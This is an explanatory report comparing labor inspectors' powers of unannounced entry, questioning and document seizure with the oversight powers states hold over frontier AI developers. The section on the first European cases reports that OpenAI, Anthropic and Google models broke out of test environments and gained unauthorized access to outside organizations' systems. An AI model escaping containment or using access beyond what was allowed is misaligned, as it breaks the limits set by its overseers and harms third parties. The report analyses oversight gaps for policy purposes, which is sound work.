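# What labor inspectorates with unannounced access powers suggest for overseeing AI developers

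## What is a labor inspectorate, and what is a frontier AI developer?

A labor inspectorate is the state body whose officials visit workplaces to enforce labor law. Most countries have one. Its inspectors may enter a factory, farm or office without warning, question the staff and read the employer's records, and in some countries they can halt dangerous work immediately. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, face much lighter checks. Outsiders mostly see what a company has published, invited them to see, or agreed by contract to show them. Labor inspectors have held stronger powers for nearly two centuries, so there is a long record of what such powers achieve and how they fail.

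### An inspector's week

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is the United Nations agency that drafts labor treaties. Its *Guidelines on general principles of labour inspection* (2022) recommend that inspectors spend most of their time visiting workplaces. Before a visit, the inspector reads the company's file, which covers its number of workers, machines, chemicals, past accidents, past violations and confirmed complaints. As a general rule, the inspector arrives unannounced. On site, the inspector interviews people, reviews documents and sometimes takes a sample of material for testing. The inspector then writes a factual report, ideally within a week for a routine visit, and later returns to see whether the employer has fixed the problem. Inspectors spend much of their remaining time handling complaints and questions from the public.

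Under the main treaty on the subject, the ILO's *Labour Inspection Convention, 1947 (No. 81)*, inspectorates enforce the law on hours, wages, safety, child labor and related matters. They also advise employers and workers on how to comply, and report to the government any abuse that existing law does not cover.

Inspectors may enforce the law by warning or advising instead of starting proceedings, and in most countries they cannot prosecute. They report the violation to the public prosecutor, who may take the case to court or drop it, according to the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Labour Inspection* (2011), a reference article whose text dates largely from the 1990s. *Labour Inspection* also reports, without figures, an expert view that inspectors get the best results when they spend most of their effort teaching managers and workers at the workplace. It adds that inspectors who cannot call on penalties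 lose their credibility.

Inspectors' duty to report gaps in the law ranks equally with enforcement, but the ILO Encyclopaedia describes it as often neglected. It could matter a good deal at AI companies, where much of the law is only a year or two old and inspectors would often find things that legislators had not anticipated. Inspectors can compel only what the law already requires, so all they can do about such things is report them and give advice. An inspector who thinks the legal minimum wage is too low, for example, cannot order a raise.

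### From four inspectors to a treaty

Britain had laws on child labor in its mills before 1833, but mill owners evaded them. The Factory Act of 1833 barred children under nine from the mills and limited those aged 9 to 13 to 48 hours a week. It also created four inspectors, under the Home Office, to enforce it. According to the UK Parliament account, they had 4,000 mills to cover, and owners widely evaded this Act too. History of OSH, a website on the history of workplace safety, puts the number nearer 3,000, so each inspector had an average of 750 to 1,000 mills. The same inspector could enter mills, question workers, make regulations and use the enforcement powers of a magistrate to penalize owners who broke them.

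Later reforms gradually took away inspectors' judicial powers and left them as salaried civil servants. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Labour Relations Aspects of Labour Inspection* (2011) describes an earlier stage, in which countries relied on unpaid volunteers to protect women and children in industry. The volunteers did not do the job faithfully, and states replaced them with paid officials who had legal powers. The article wrongly dates Britain's first official inspectorate to 1878, when inspectors had already been at work for 45 years. The Factory and Workshop Act of that year brought almost all of manufacturing under the law, according to the Science Museum Group's *Ministry of Labour (H.M. Factory Inspectorate)*.

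The idea became international after the First World War. The Treaty of Versailles, which founded the ILO, included the principle that every state should run an inspection system with women among its inspectors. The ILO then began to adopt labor conventions, and the need to enforce them led to a first set of general principles on inspection in 1923, according to the National Library of New Zealand's *Labour Inspection in Industry and Commerce*, a 1947 parliamentary paper. The 1923 principles were a non-binding recommendation. On 11 July 1947 the ILO's conference adopted a binding convention, No. 81, which came into force in April 1950 after Norway and India had ratified it.

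The first part of Convention No. 81 covers industry, and the second extends the same rules to commerce. Inspectors must be public officials with secure jobs, independent of changes of government. The treaty also covers their numbers and equipment, their right of entry, their power over dangerous work, and the penalties that must back up these powers. Inspectors may hold no interest in the companies they supervise, must keep trade secrets even after leaving the service, and may never tell an employer that a complaint prompted a visit.

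On 7 August 2026, Nepal became the 152nd state to ratify the ILO's Labour Inspection Convention, according to Diplomat Nepal's *Nepal Deposits Instruments of Ratification of the Labour Inspection Convention* (2026). The ILO has 187 members, so this is one of its most widely accepted treaties. Most frontier AI developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, and neither country appears among the parties in UNHCR's *ILO Convention C081*, a list from November 2024, or in the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Convention concerning labour inspection in industry and commerce*. Britain, where Google DeepMind is based, ratified in 1949 but opted out of the part on commerce.

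The treaty concerns conditions of work and the protection of workers. Even if all three ratified it in full, an inspector could walk into an AI company to check how many hours the engineers work but would have no right to examine the model they were building.

### What the ILO can do to a state

Each state that ratifies must publish a yearly report on its inspectorate, with figures on staff, workplaces, visits, violations, penalties, accidents and occupational diseases, and send a copy to the ILO. The state also reports at intervals on its law and practice. The Committee of Experts on the Application of Conventions and Recommendations, a body of about twenty independent jurists, reads these reports alongside comments from unions and employers, and publishes its criticisms. It also surveys whole subjects across countries, and produced six surveys on labor inspection between 1951 and 2006.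 Every year a committee of the ILO's conference calls some governments to explain themselves in public.

Beyond that, the ILO has few enforcement powers. It can appoint a commission of inquiry after a formal complaint, and if a government ignores the commission, the conference can recommend action by other members. It first did so in 2000, against Myanmar, over forced labor. It cannot fine a government, and it has no inspectors of its own to send into a country uninvited. ILO Encyclopaedia notes that states "all too often" overlook even their obligation to submit yearly reports.

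A state may also withdraw from Convention No. 81, but only during a one-year window that opens every ten years, next in April 2030. The withdrawal takes effect a year after the state registers it. Brazil, under military rule, used this window in 1971 and ratified the convention again on 11 October 1989.

So the ILO supervises governments in roughly the way that outsiders now supervise AI developers, through disclosure, expert comment and public embarrassment. National law provides the power to enter workplaces and to punish anyone who tries to keep inspectors out. If states ever wrote a treaty on inspecting AI companies, it would probably also depend on national inspectorates.

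### Brazil's labor auditors

Brazil's labor inspectors, called labor auditors (*auditores-fiscais do trabalho*), are career federal officials who are hired through a competitive public exam and hold permanent posts in the Ministry of Labor and Employment. The same official may check whether a worker is on the payroll, whether the employer has paid into the worker's severance fund, whether a machine has a guard, and whether anyone on the site is a child or is working under coercion. Belgium has divided this work among separate services for safety, health, employment conditions and social contributions.

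The best-known part of the Brazilian service is the Special Mobile Inspection Group, which the ministry created in 1995 to find and free people in conditions analogous to slavery. Brazilian law defines these conditions as forced labor, debt bondage, degrading conditions or exhausting working days. At the time, the government had only just admitted that the problem existed, although Bishop Pedro Casaldáliga had denounced it in a 1971 pastoral letter. Civil society groups took the case of José Pereira to the inter-American human rights system. Pereira was a farm worker who nearly died in 1989 while escaping from an estate in Pará, and a companion who fled with him was killed.

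The Senado Federal's *38ª Sessão Especial* (2025), the transcript of a Senate session for the group's thirtieth anniversary, describes how the group works. A complaint comes in, often anonymously, through an online system built with ILO support. Staff check the information and plan the operation. A team then travels to the site, and if the auditors find slavery-like conditions, they remove the workers at once, work out what the employer owes them and open cases against the employer. Labor auditors lead the team. Federal police protect it and gather evidence, labor prosecutors pursue compensation, and public defenders represent the workers. The auditors need this protection. In January 2004, at Unaí, gunmen killed three auditors and their driver, who were investigating slave labor on bean farms.

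Speakers at the session said the group had carried out more than 8,000 operations and freed about 65,000 or 66,000 people. In 2024 alone, 1,035 operations freed more than 2,000 workers and recovered over R$7 million in pay. These figures come from an anniversary celebration and count only what inspectors found. They don't measure how many people remained in such conditions or how many employers changed their ways for fear of a visit.

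Brazil is a useful case for AI oversight partly because its inspectors hold most of the powers that people propose for AI regulators, including the power to close a site. The results are also unusually public, because the labor ministry publishes a register of employers caught using slave labor, the "dirty list" (*lista suja*). Inspectors have recently clashed publicly with the ministry over which employers belong on the list, so the case includes a test of their independence as well as a success story.

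### What AI developers do

A frontier AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. During a training run, thousands of specialized chips in a data center adjust the weights for weeks or months until the model predicts its training data well. Further training then shapes how the model responds and acts. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, and a thief can copy the weights like any other file.

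Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers have tended to use computing power instead. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup>. Both thresholds are rough, since engineers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing.

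Few companies can pay for training on this scale. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models. Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, are some way behind. Overseeing perhaps a dozen companies, on a generous count, is a very different problem from overseeing several thousand textile mills with four inspectors.

Developers usually use a new model inside the company before releasing it to the public. It may write code, run experiments or help train the next model. This is called internal deployment. It can last for months, and the company may never release the model. Any check that begins at public release misses this period.

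Regulators worry mostly about harms to people other than the AI developer's own workers. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI names four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; manipulation of people; and loss of control, where a model acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot reliably correct or stop it.

### When a feature carries over

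AI oversight doesn't require labor inspectors to examine model weights. The ILO guidelines already accept that specialist regulators may be the right people to handle nuclear materials or hazardous chemicals, with the labor inspectorate cooperating. Individual features of the inspectorate's design might still carry over to AI oversight. For each feature, we need to find out what makes it work in labor inspection and whether the same condition exists at an AI company.

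Brazil's mobile group depends on complaints, which work because the person who suffers the abuse is on the site and knows about it. Even so, the ILO warns that the most vulnerable workers often do not complain, and advises inspectorates to plan visits on their own initiative as well. At an AI company, the people at risk are mostly outside and don't know what happens in a training run. The employees do know, but they are well paid, often own shares in the company, and are not the ones in danger. Some may still speak up out of conscience or alarm. An inspectorate that relied on their complaints would depend on a different motive from the one that leads a farm worker in Pará to report his employer, and it would need to protect and encourage its informants accordingly.

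## What may a labor inspector enter and examine?

Someone at a factory may want to refuse entry to an inspector who arrives because of a complaint or an annual plan. Article 12 of Convention No. 81 (C81) sets out what inspectors may do in that situation, and Article 15 sets out their duties to the employer. Some states, including Brazil, have given their inspectors broader powers than the treaty requires.

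### Getting in

Under the ILO convention, inspectors with proper credentials may enter any workplace "liable to inspection" at any hour of the day or night, without previous notice. A workplace is liable to inspection if inspectors have labor law to enforce there. If they merely have reasonable cause to believe that a building is such a place, they may enter it only by day. Inspectors could walk into a garment factory at three in the morning, but would have to wait for daylight to enter a house they reasonably believe contains a sewing shop. The daytime rule protects people whose premises turn out not to be workplaces, but it also makes a hidden workshop that runs only at night harder to inspect.

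Under the convention, inspectors do not need anyone's permission to enter. Some countries have nonetheless required them to warn the employer or get another government agency's consent. In its 2022 guidelines, the ILO calls such laws incompatible with the convention and recommends removing them. It also advises inspectorates not to strictly limit the length of visits or let a checklist stop inspectors from looking at other things.

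Once inside, inspectors must tell the employer or a representative that they are there, unless they think this would harm the inspection. For example, an inspector can count the people on a night shift before the manager has time to send unregistered workers home.

Article 12 does not cover what happens if an employer refuses to let an inspector in, and the convention gives inspectors no power to break in. It requires each state to have adequate penalties for obstructing inspectors, and to enforce those penalties, but leaves the details to national law.

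### Questions, papers and samples

Inspectors may carry out any examination, test or enquiry they consider necessary to satisfy themselves that the employer is observing the law. Inspectors, not employers, judge what is necessary, but they must keep to that purpose, so a visit is not a general search of the business.

The convention also lets inspectors question the employer or the staff, alone or in front of witnesses, on anything that concerns the application of the law. The option to question people alone matters because few workers will describe unpaid overtime with their supervisor in the room. The convention does not state whether people have to answer, and national law determines whether silence counts as obstruction.

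Inspectors may also demand and copy books, registers and other documents, but only those that national law on working conditions requires the employer to keep. This includes a wage register but probably not an engineer's private notes about a dangerous machine. To obtain the notes, an inspector would have to rely on the general wording about examination and enquiry, or on a broader national law. If the law does not require a record, the inspector may have no document to demand.

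Inspectors may make employers post the notices required by law, so that workers know their rights. They may also take samples of materials and substances for analysis, provided they tell the employer what they took. The 1947 drafters had substances such as dusts and solvents in mind, and a separate article requires states to involve doctors, engineers, electricians and chemists in inspection work. The ILO's later guidelines suggest that inspectorates explore forensic examination of electronic records, and allow remote checks for reading documents, taking testimony or confirming a repair from photographs.

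### What inspectors owe the employer

Article 15 prohibits inspectors from having direct or indirect interests in the companies they inspect and from revealing those companies' manufacturing secrets, commercial secrets or working processes. States must enforce the secrecy rule with penalties or disciplinary measures, but national law may make exceptions to both rules.

The secrecy duty weakens an employer's best argument for keeping inspectors away from a production line. Because inspectors face punishment for revealing a process, a chemical company can hardly refuse to show it to them for fear that competitors might learn of it.

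Both rules would be harder to apply at a frontier AI developer. An inspectorate would want to hire people who had worked at such companies, and some of them would still hold shares. Article 15 bars even an indirect interest, so they would be disqualified until they sold. The secrecy rule forbids former inspectors to reveal what they saw, but not to use it. A former inspector who joined a rival developer could steer its research away from a dead end without telling anyone why. AI legislation that borrowed the rule would probably need a waiting period before inspectors could work for the companies they had inspected.

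### Where the powers stop

The clearest limit on entry concerns private homes, though states may also exempt mining and transport from Convention No. 81. The ILO's 1969 convention on labor inspection in agriculture (No. 129) gives inspectors nearly the same powers as No. 81, but they may not enter the farm operator's private home without the operator's consent or a special authorization from the competent authority. Farmers often live where their workers work, so the drafters had to separate the home from the workplace.

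The agricultural convention is wider in one respect, because it lets inspectors question "any other person in the undertaking" as well as the employer and staff. On a farm, that could include a contractor's crew or a relative who helps with the harvest.

Brazil sets stricter limits on inspecting homes where domestic workers are employed. Under Complementary Law 150 of 2015, an auditor who wants to check a maid's or nanny's conditions in the employer's house must schedule the visit and agree on it with the employer beforehand. Even a strong inspectorate therefore needs the employer's consent to enter some workplaces. This gives an employer with something to hide time to prepare, and a domestic worker who lives in the house may have no other way to meet an inspector.

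### Brazil's rules

Brazil dates its labor inspection to a decree of January 1891, according to labor ministry slides (Vaz, 2026). Auditors' powers now come mainly from the Consolidated Labor Laws (CLT), whose current wording appears in the Câmara dos Deputados' *Decreto-Lei 5452* (1943), and from the inspection regulation in the Presidência da República's *Decreto nº 4.552, de 27 de dezembro de 2002* (2002). Vaz still listed the 2002 decree as the governing regulation in April 2026.

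Under the decree, auditors may enter any public or private workplace without notice, on any day and at any hour. This includes nonprofit institutions, the premises of self-employed professionals, and foreign ships in Brazilian waters. The decree has no separate daytime rule for suspected workplaces. Auditors must normally show their credential on arrival, but they may look around first if they think identifying themselves would spoil the inspection. They may not demand documents until they have shown the credential.

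Article 630 of the CLT gives auditors free access to every part of the site. It obliges managers to explain whatever the auditors need to know and to produce any document that concerns compliance with labor protection law. Employers must keep these documents at the workplace, though an auditor may, as an exception, let them present the documents at a fixed day and hour. The treaty's document rule is narrower and covers only records the law prescribes.

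The 2002 decree lets auditors copy files, including electronic ones. Unlike C81, it also lets them seize the files, with a written record of what they took, if the files are evidence of a violation or the auditors need to examine them. Auditors may also take away equipment and samples, call in outside specialists, and use government or accredited laboratories.

An employer who refuses access, withholds explanations or fails to produce documents commits the offense of resisting or obstructing inspection. The police must help if the auditors ask. The Câmara dos Deputados text still sets the fine at between half and five times a regional minimum wage, a unit that Brazil replaced with a single national wage in the 1980s. Officials must consider the offender's finances when they set the amount, but they can't exceed the ceiling, which is trivial for a large company. Refusing entry could be cheaper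 for such a company if the fine were the only consequence. Police assistance and the power to seize files do more than the fine to make refusal pointless.

Brazilian auditors can also inspect an employer without visiting the workplace. The Ministério do Trabalho e Previdência's *Instrução Normativa MTP nº 2, de 8 de novembro de 2021* (2021), the ministry's manual of procedure, calls this indirect inspection. Auditors compare official databases, find signs of a violation, and write to the employer to ask for documents or explanations. An employer who does not answer commits the same offense as one who withholds records on site. The ministry may also write before the inspection begins, to point out a possible violation and give the employer a chance to correct it.

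Brazil gives notice of some inspections and not others, depending on the evidence. An employer cannot hide a missing payment to a worker's severance fund, because government records already show it, but could use a warning to send unregistered workers away within an hour. Lawmakers who want to inspect AI developers would likewise need to consider, for each piece of evidence, whether the company could alter or remove it between the notice and the visit.

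### When the first visit may only advise

Brazilian auditors must sometimes follow the "double visit" rule. On the first visit they explain the law and set a date to return, and they may penalize a violation only if they find it again. The CLT applies this rule to new laws and regulations, and to the first inspection of a newly opened workplace. The 2002 decree adds workplaces with up to ten workers, and small businesses as defined by a separate law. Outside these cases, an auditor who finds a violation generally has to write an infraction notice, the formal charge that can lead to a fine, or face administrative liability.

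The rule's grace period for a new law or a new site ends after ninety days. In a workplace with up to ten workers, the decree allows an immediate notice if the employer has failed to register a worker, repeated an offense, committed fraud, or resisted inspection. Unregistered workers are common in slave labor cases, so a small farm's size would rarely protect it from an immediate notice in such a case.

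Brazil has since put more emphasis on advice. Under a decree of November 2021, officials may run collective prevention campaigns that include instruction visits scheduled in advance, and auditors may not issue infraction notices during them. Findes' *Informe Estrategico* (2021), a briefing from an industry federation, explained this to employers in a longer account of fines and stop orders. The decree did not abolish unannounced visits, but scheduled visits leave auditors less time for them.

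Starting with advice is reasonable for a bakery with six employees that may not have heard of a new rule. The case is weaker for an AI developer with a legal department that probably lobbied on the draft law. A developer could also begin and finish a training run within the ninety days, before any inspector was allowed to do more than give advice.

### A raid on a ranch in Pará

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights described one of the mobile group's early operations in its 2016 judgment on Fazenda Brasil Verde, a cattle ranch in southern Pará. In 2000 a recruiter signed up men in Barras, a town in the northeastern state of Piauí, with the promise of good pay and an advance on their wages. They traveled for about three days by bus, train and truck to the ranch, where they had to hand over their work cards and sign blank documents. They slept in crowded sheds without electricity and worked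 about twelve hours a day under armed guard, and the ranch deducted the cost of their food from their wages.

Two young men ran away after a beating and reached the town of Marabá. The federal police there turned them away during Carnival. The men then went to the Pastoral Land Commission, a Catholic organization that helps rural workers, which took down their account and passed it to the labor ministry. Inspectors arrived at the ranch on 15 March with federal police officers. They interviewed the workers, who said they wanted to leave, and made the ranch pay them what it owed. The Court counted 85 rescued workers and held Brazil responsible for violating their rights.

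Most of the rules for such an operation are newer than this raid. Today it would begin with a written service order, which can assign a whole team of auditors. A separate order, the Ministério do Trabalho e Previdência's *Portaria nº 547, de 22 de outubro de 2021* (2021), covers the mobile groups and the safety of their members. The auditors would ask for a police escort and arrive when they expected to find people working. They could go straight to the sheds and fields and show their credentials afterwards.

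Interviews would come next. When auditors check whether workers are registered, they first have to establish who is actually working there, through interviews, time records or any other means. They may question workers and managers on any matter of labor law and ask for identity papers. If the employer is holding those papers, that can be revealing in itself. The auditors then show their credentials, if they have not already done so, and turn to the documents, copying what they need and seizing what proves a violation.

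Auditors must write infraction notices on site, or within 24 hours if they record a good reason for the delay. A notice is valid without the employer's signature. Once it is written, nobody may destroy it, and the auditor must submit it even if it contains a mistake, which leaves little room for the auditor and employer to settle the matter privately. The employer then has ten days to present a defense. Brazilian companies must also keep an inspection book, in which the auditor enters the date, the times of arrival and departure, the irregularities found and the deadlines for correcting them. An auditor who leaves something out in bad faith risks suspension for up to thirty days.

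The Brasil Verde case also shows that inspectors' use of these powers can depend on workers escaping and reporting the conditions. Inspectors visited the ranch in 1997 after two workers escaped. In 2000 the ministry again learned of the conditions there because other men escaped on foot and found someone willing to listen.

### British and American variants

Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 gives safety inspectors wider powers than C81 in some respects and narrower ones in others. They may enter at any reasonable time, or at any time if they think the situation is or may be dangerous. They may bring a police officer if they expect serious obstruction. They can take photographs and measurements, dismantle or test an article that appears to have caused danger, and order the employer to leave part of a site undisturbed. They may also demand any document they need to see for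 an investigation, even if the law did not require the company to keep it, unless legal privilege protects it.

The British rule on questioning is also stricter. Anyone whom an inspector reasonably believes to have relevant information must answer and sign a declaration that the answers are true, but prosecutors cannot use the answers as evidence against that person. C81 leaves open whether answers can be used in this way. The British protection would suit a company where the people who know most about a risk may also have helped to create it.

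The 1974 Act also requires employers to protect the public from risks their business creates, and inspectors enforce this duty with the same powers. The British example suggests that a state can extend an ordinary workplace inspectorate's role to public risks without new powers of entry, although it still needs a law that defines the risk.

American inspectors have less freedom to enter workplaces. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires them to present credentials to the person in charge, then allows them to enter without delay at reasonable times and to question employers and employees in private. An employer who objects to the inspection can insist on a warrant.

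The American statute, however, is stricter than C81 about secrecy. Anyone who gives advance notice of an inspection without authorization commits a crime, punishable by up to six months in prison, a fine of up to $1,000, or both. Federal rules allow notice in a few situations, such as when a warning would let the employer remove an imminent danger to workers sooner, and then usually no more than 24 hours ahead. C81 protects the inspector's right to arrive unannounced but has no specific penalty for an official who tips off the company. The American offense would be worth copying for AI oversight, because there are so few frontier developers to inspect that a single tip-off could remove most of an inspectorate's element of surprise.

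### A site, records and people

All these laws depend on the inspector knowing where to go. C81 gives inspectors a stronger power of entry at known workplaces than at suspected ones. In the Brasil Verde case, the ministry had to learn from escaped workers what was happening inside. An AI developer's head office is easy to find, but the data center where its model is training may belong to another company in another country.

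Inspectors also need records to examine. The treaty lets them see the documents that the state requires employers to keep. Brazil requires employers to keep these at the workplace, though the location matters less now that employers can send documents to the ministry electronically. The duty to create records still matters, because an inspector at an AI company could demand the results of a safety test only if the law had required the company to run the test and record the results, or if, as in Britain, the inspector could ask for whatever an investigation needed.

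Inspectors also need someone on site to answer questions. At Brasil Verde, the ranch held the workers' cards and had their signatures on blank paper, so its files were of little use as evidence of what the men had agreed to, and the inspectors relied on what the workers told them. A training run needs few people on site, and an inspector who entered a data center at three in the morning might find only a security guard and a technician who did not know which model was running.

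## Can states enter AI companies in the same way?

Laws on AI developers give officials some of a labor inspector's powers but not others. The European Union can demand a model's source code and weights, but its rules on models do not let officials into the building where engineers trained it. South Korean officials can enter a developer's building but must usually give a week's notice. American officials mostly read what companies send them and test models by agreement with the companies.

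### What Europe can demand

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for AI systems, which are products such as chatbots that companies build on models. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules on models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to compel developers to cooperate.

Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand documents and information. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model if those documents are insufficient, or if it is investigating a risk to the EU as a whole. Article 93 lets the Commission request corrective measures, including withdrawal of the model from the market. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes these powers as an escalating sequence. If a developer facing corrective measures offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding and take no further action.

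The evaluation power resembles an inspector's right to take samples, and in some ways it goes further. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials may request the source code, the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and as much access as the company gives its own employees. The developer may not set technical limits that hinder a proper evaluation. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, so the company knows that a test is under way but cannot see their questions.

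The developer gets plenty of warning before the test itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* requires the AI Office to first consult a board of member-state representatives. The office must then state the purpose, reasons, deadline and possible fines in its request. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer beforehand about its internal testing and safeguards. A developer acting in bad faith could use that time to delete logs, or to train an embarrassing behavior out of the copy it hands over.

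Articles 91 to 93 give officials no right to question an engineer alone. The people who legally represent the company provide the access, so the AI Office deals mainly with managers and lawyers. Under similar rules, inspectors at Fazenda Brasil Verde would have had to ask the ranch manager about the sheds.

### Where the Commission can walk in

The Commission has entered company premises for decades in other fields. Under Regulation 1/2003, officials who suspect a cartel can enter a company's offices, copy records, seal rooms and ask any member of staff to explain facts or documents. They usually arrive unannounced, in a "dawn raid". If the Commission has ordered the inspection by formal decision, the company must submit, and national police help the officials if it refuses. In 2008 the Commission fined the German energy company E.ON €38 million over a broken seal at its Munich offices. EU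 courts require the Commission to hold serious indications of a violation before a raid, so its officials cannot make routine visits as labor inspectors do.

The Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, gives the Commission similar powers over platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Inspectors can also demand explanations of a company's algorithms. In 2025 OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function. If the Commission designates a service as a very large search engine, its officials gain a right to enter the company's premises, but only to check compliance with the Act.

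The AI Act's rules on AI systems also draw on an entry power. Market surveillance authorities are the national bodies that check products on sale, such as toys and machinery. Regulation 2019/1020 lets them make unannounced on-site inspections, enter any premises a business uses for its trade, and buy samples under a false identity. Article 74 of the AI Act applies that regulation to AI systems and allows authorities to do some of the checks remotely. Under Article 75, the AI Office takes this role when one company has developed both the system and the model it runs on, as OpenAI has with ChatGPT.

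The Digital Omnibus amendments, in force since 27 July 2026, made the AI Office the only supervisor of such systems. CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions that include law enforcement, border management and some financial institutions. One draft from the governments' negotiations gave the AI Office the power to carry out physical inspections modelled on those in competition law, with access to "premises, documents, employees and data", according to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act*. The law firm Orrick's summary of the final text, *EU AI Act Update* (2026), describes expanded and clarified powers under Article 75.

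Article 75, however, concerns AI systems. An official who entered an office to check ChatGPT would have no clear authority to examine a model that OpenAI was still training or using only in-house. Neither Articles 91 to 93 nor the July regulation on evaluations allows officials to enter premises to inspect models.

### The first European cases

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the AI model-hosting platform Hugging Face. Anthropic reported that one of its models had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The requests cover security (including whether the test environments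 can contain the models), outside evaluation, and monitoring of how people use the models.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the Commission may open formal investigations of both companies in December 2026, though the decision may slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. About five months after the first disclosure, the regulator was still relying on what the companies had written. In the Brasil Verde case, labor inspectors reached the ranch within weeks of the men's escape.

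The Commission may also lack authority over the incidents. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a company puts a model on the market, and lawyers argue that this covers both cases. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and an agent that breaks into Hugging Face affects a real company's systems. But the Act defines such testing as something a company does deliberately outside the laboratory to gather data, so the developers can argue that an accident does not count.

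The Commission has other arguments. Stanciuc's account of the Bloomberg report mentions the view that the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risk during internal research. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover even models that a company never releases. This argument would be easier to defend where the company already sells products built on the same model. The dispute will matter beyond these two companies, because Google reported a similar incident in September, in which a Gemini model entered the systems of three companies (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

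Labor law applies to a workplace as soon as people work there, so an inspector may enter a factory that has not yet shipped anything. The AI Act applies mainly through the sale of a product, so an AI inspectorate would need explicit legal authority over training and internal deployment, just as Convention No. 81 explicitly covers workplaces.

### South Korea, China and Brazil

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, comes closer to a labor inspector's right of entry. If the science ministry suspects a violation or receives a complaint, its officials may enter an AI company's offices and examine its books, documents and other items. The Act covers duties such as labeling AI output and managing the risks of very large models. South Korea's general law on administrative investigations normally requires seven days' written notice, but officials may skip it if a warning would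 let the company destroy evidence.

That is a sensible rule for a digital workplace, since the same test separates a missing severance payment from a hidden worker in Brazil. But the law requires a suspicion or a complaint first, so officials cannot visit a company just because it develops AI. The maximum fine, 30 million won (about $20,000), would be negligible for a large company.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI services also provide for official inspections. Providers must cooperate and, if asked, explain the source, scale and type of their training data, their labeling rules and how their algorithms work. The rules apply to services for the public in China, so they largely don't cover models that a company uses only internally.

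Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill, PL 2338, in December 2024, and the Chamber of Deputies set up a special committee on it in 2025. The Senate's version has the national data-protection authority coordinate a network of existing regulators, each responsible for AI in its own sector. It does not give the labor ministry's inspectors the job of inspecting AI models.

### American laws on disclosure

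California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and send that office summaries of the risks from internal deployment. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes this approach as one in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and government bodies verify their claims. Verification is weak under SB 53 because the law gives no official the right to enter an office, interview a researcher or run a test. The attorney general can subpoena records while investigating a violation, as with any other company. New York's RAISE Act follows the same model from January 2027, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of SB 53's 15 days.

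The proposed federal law would create more access but give most of it to private firms. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House of Representatives bill from July, would require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The largest would also have to retain a licensed verification organization, which would report at least every six months. Both kinds of firm would get access to the records, staff and systems "reasonably necessary" for their work, though a developer could require an auditor to read documents on site without taking notes.

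Federal officials would receive the reports and could ask for the material behind the verifiers' assessments. They could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model in an emergency. The bill has no provision for officials to enter a developer's premises. Large developers would have to register the addresses of all their offices in the United States, but the bill's list does not mention data centers, where the training takes place.

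The Defense Production Act, an older law from the Korean War, reaches further. It lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024, *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*), and the same section covers inspection of premises and sworn testimony. The Commerce Department relied on it in January 2024 to make developers report their safety test results, under an executive order that President Trump revoked a year later. Critics argued that Congress meant the Act to secure production, and that using it to supervise AI stretched it too far. Bullock and colleagues thought those objections weak, although no court had ruled on them. The Act expires unless Congress renews it, and the 2019 renewal ran only to September 2025, so it is a poor basis for a permanent inspectorate.

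### Testing by agreement

The US government tests frontier models before release, but at the developers' invitation. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office of the Commerce Department, has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in 2026. The Next Web reported that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models the public has never seen. Developers often supply versions with reduced safety guardrails so that testers can check whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or automate a cyberattack.

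The companies may withdraw from the arrangement at any time. The center has no subpoena power and cannot delay a release, and its staff of fewer than 200 see only what the companies choose to submit. Even so, the developers prepare special versions of their models and help the testers use them, which a hostile inspector might struggle to get them to do. Companies cooperate partly because they expect legislation if they refuse, so an administration that opposes regulation weakens its own testers.

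The UK's AI Security Institute, which opened in 2023, also tests models by agreement with their developers and has no right to enter their premises. But a safety inspector could enter Google DeepMind's London office under the 1974 Act, and the data-protection regulator can order a company to open its premises and make staff available for interview. The regulator can skip the usual notice period if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Neither has a mandate to judge whether a model is dangerous.

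The table compares the powers of public officials under these arrangements.

| Arrangement | Enter premises | Arrive unannounced | Question staff | Demand documents | Test the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor inspector, Convention No. 81 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the law requires them | Yes, by taking samples |
| EU AI Act, rules on models | No | No | No | Yes | Yes, including the weights |
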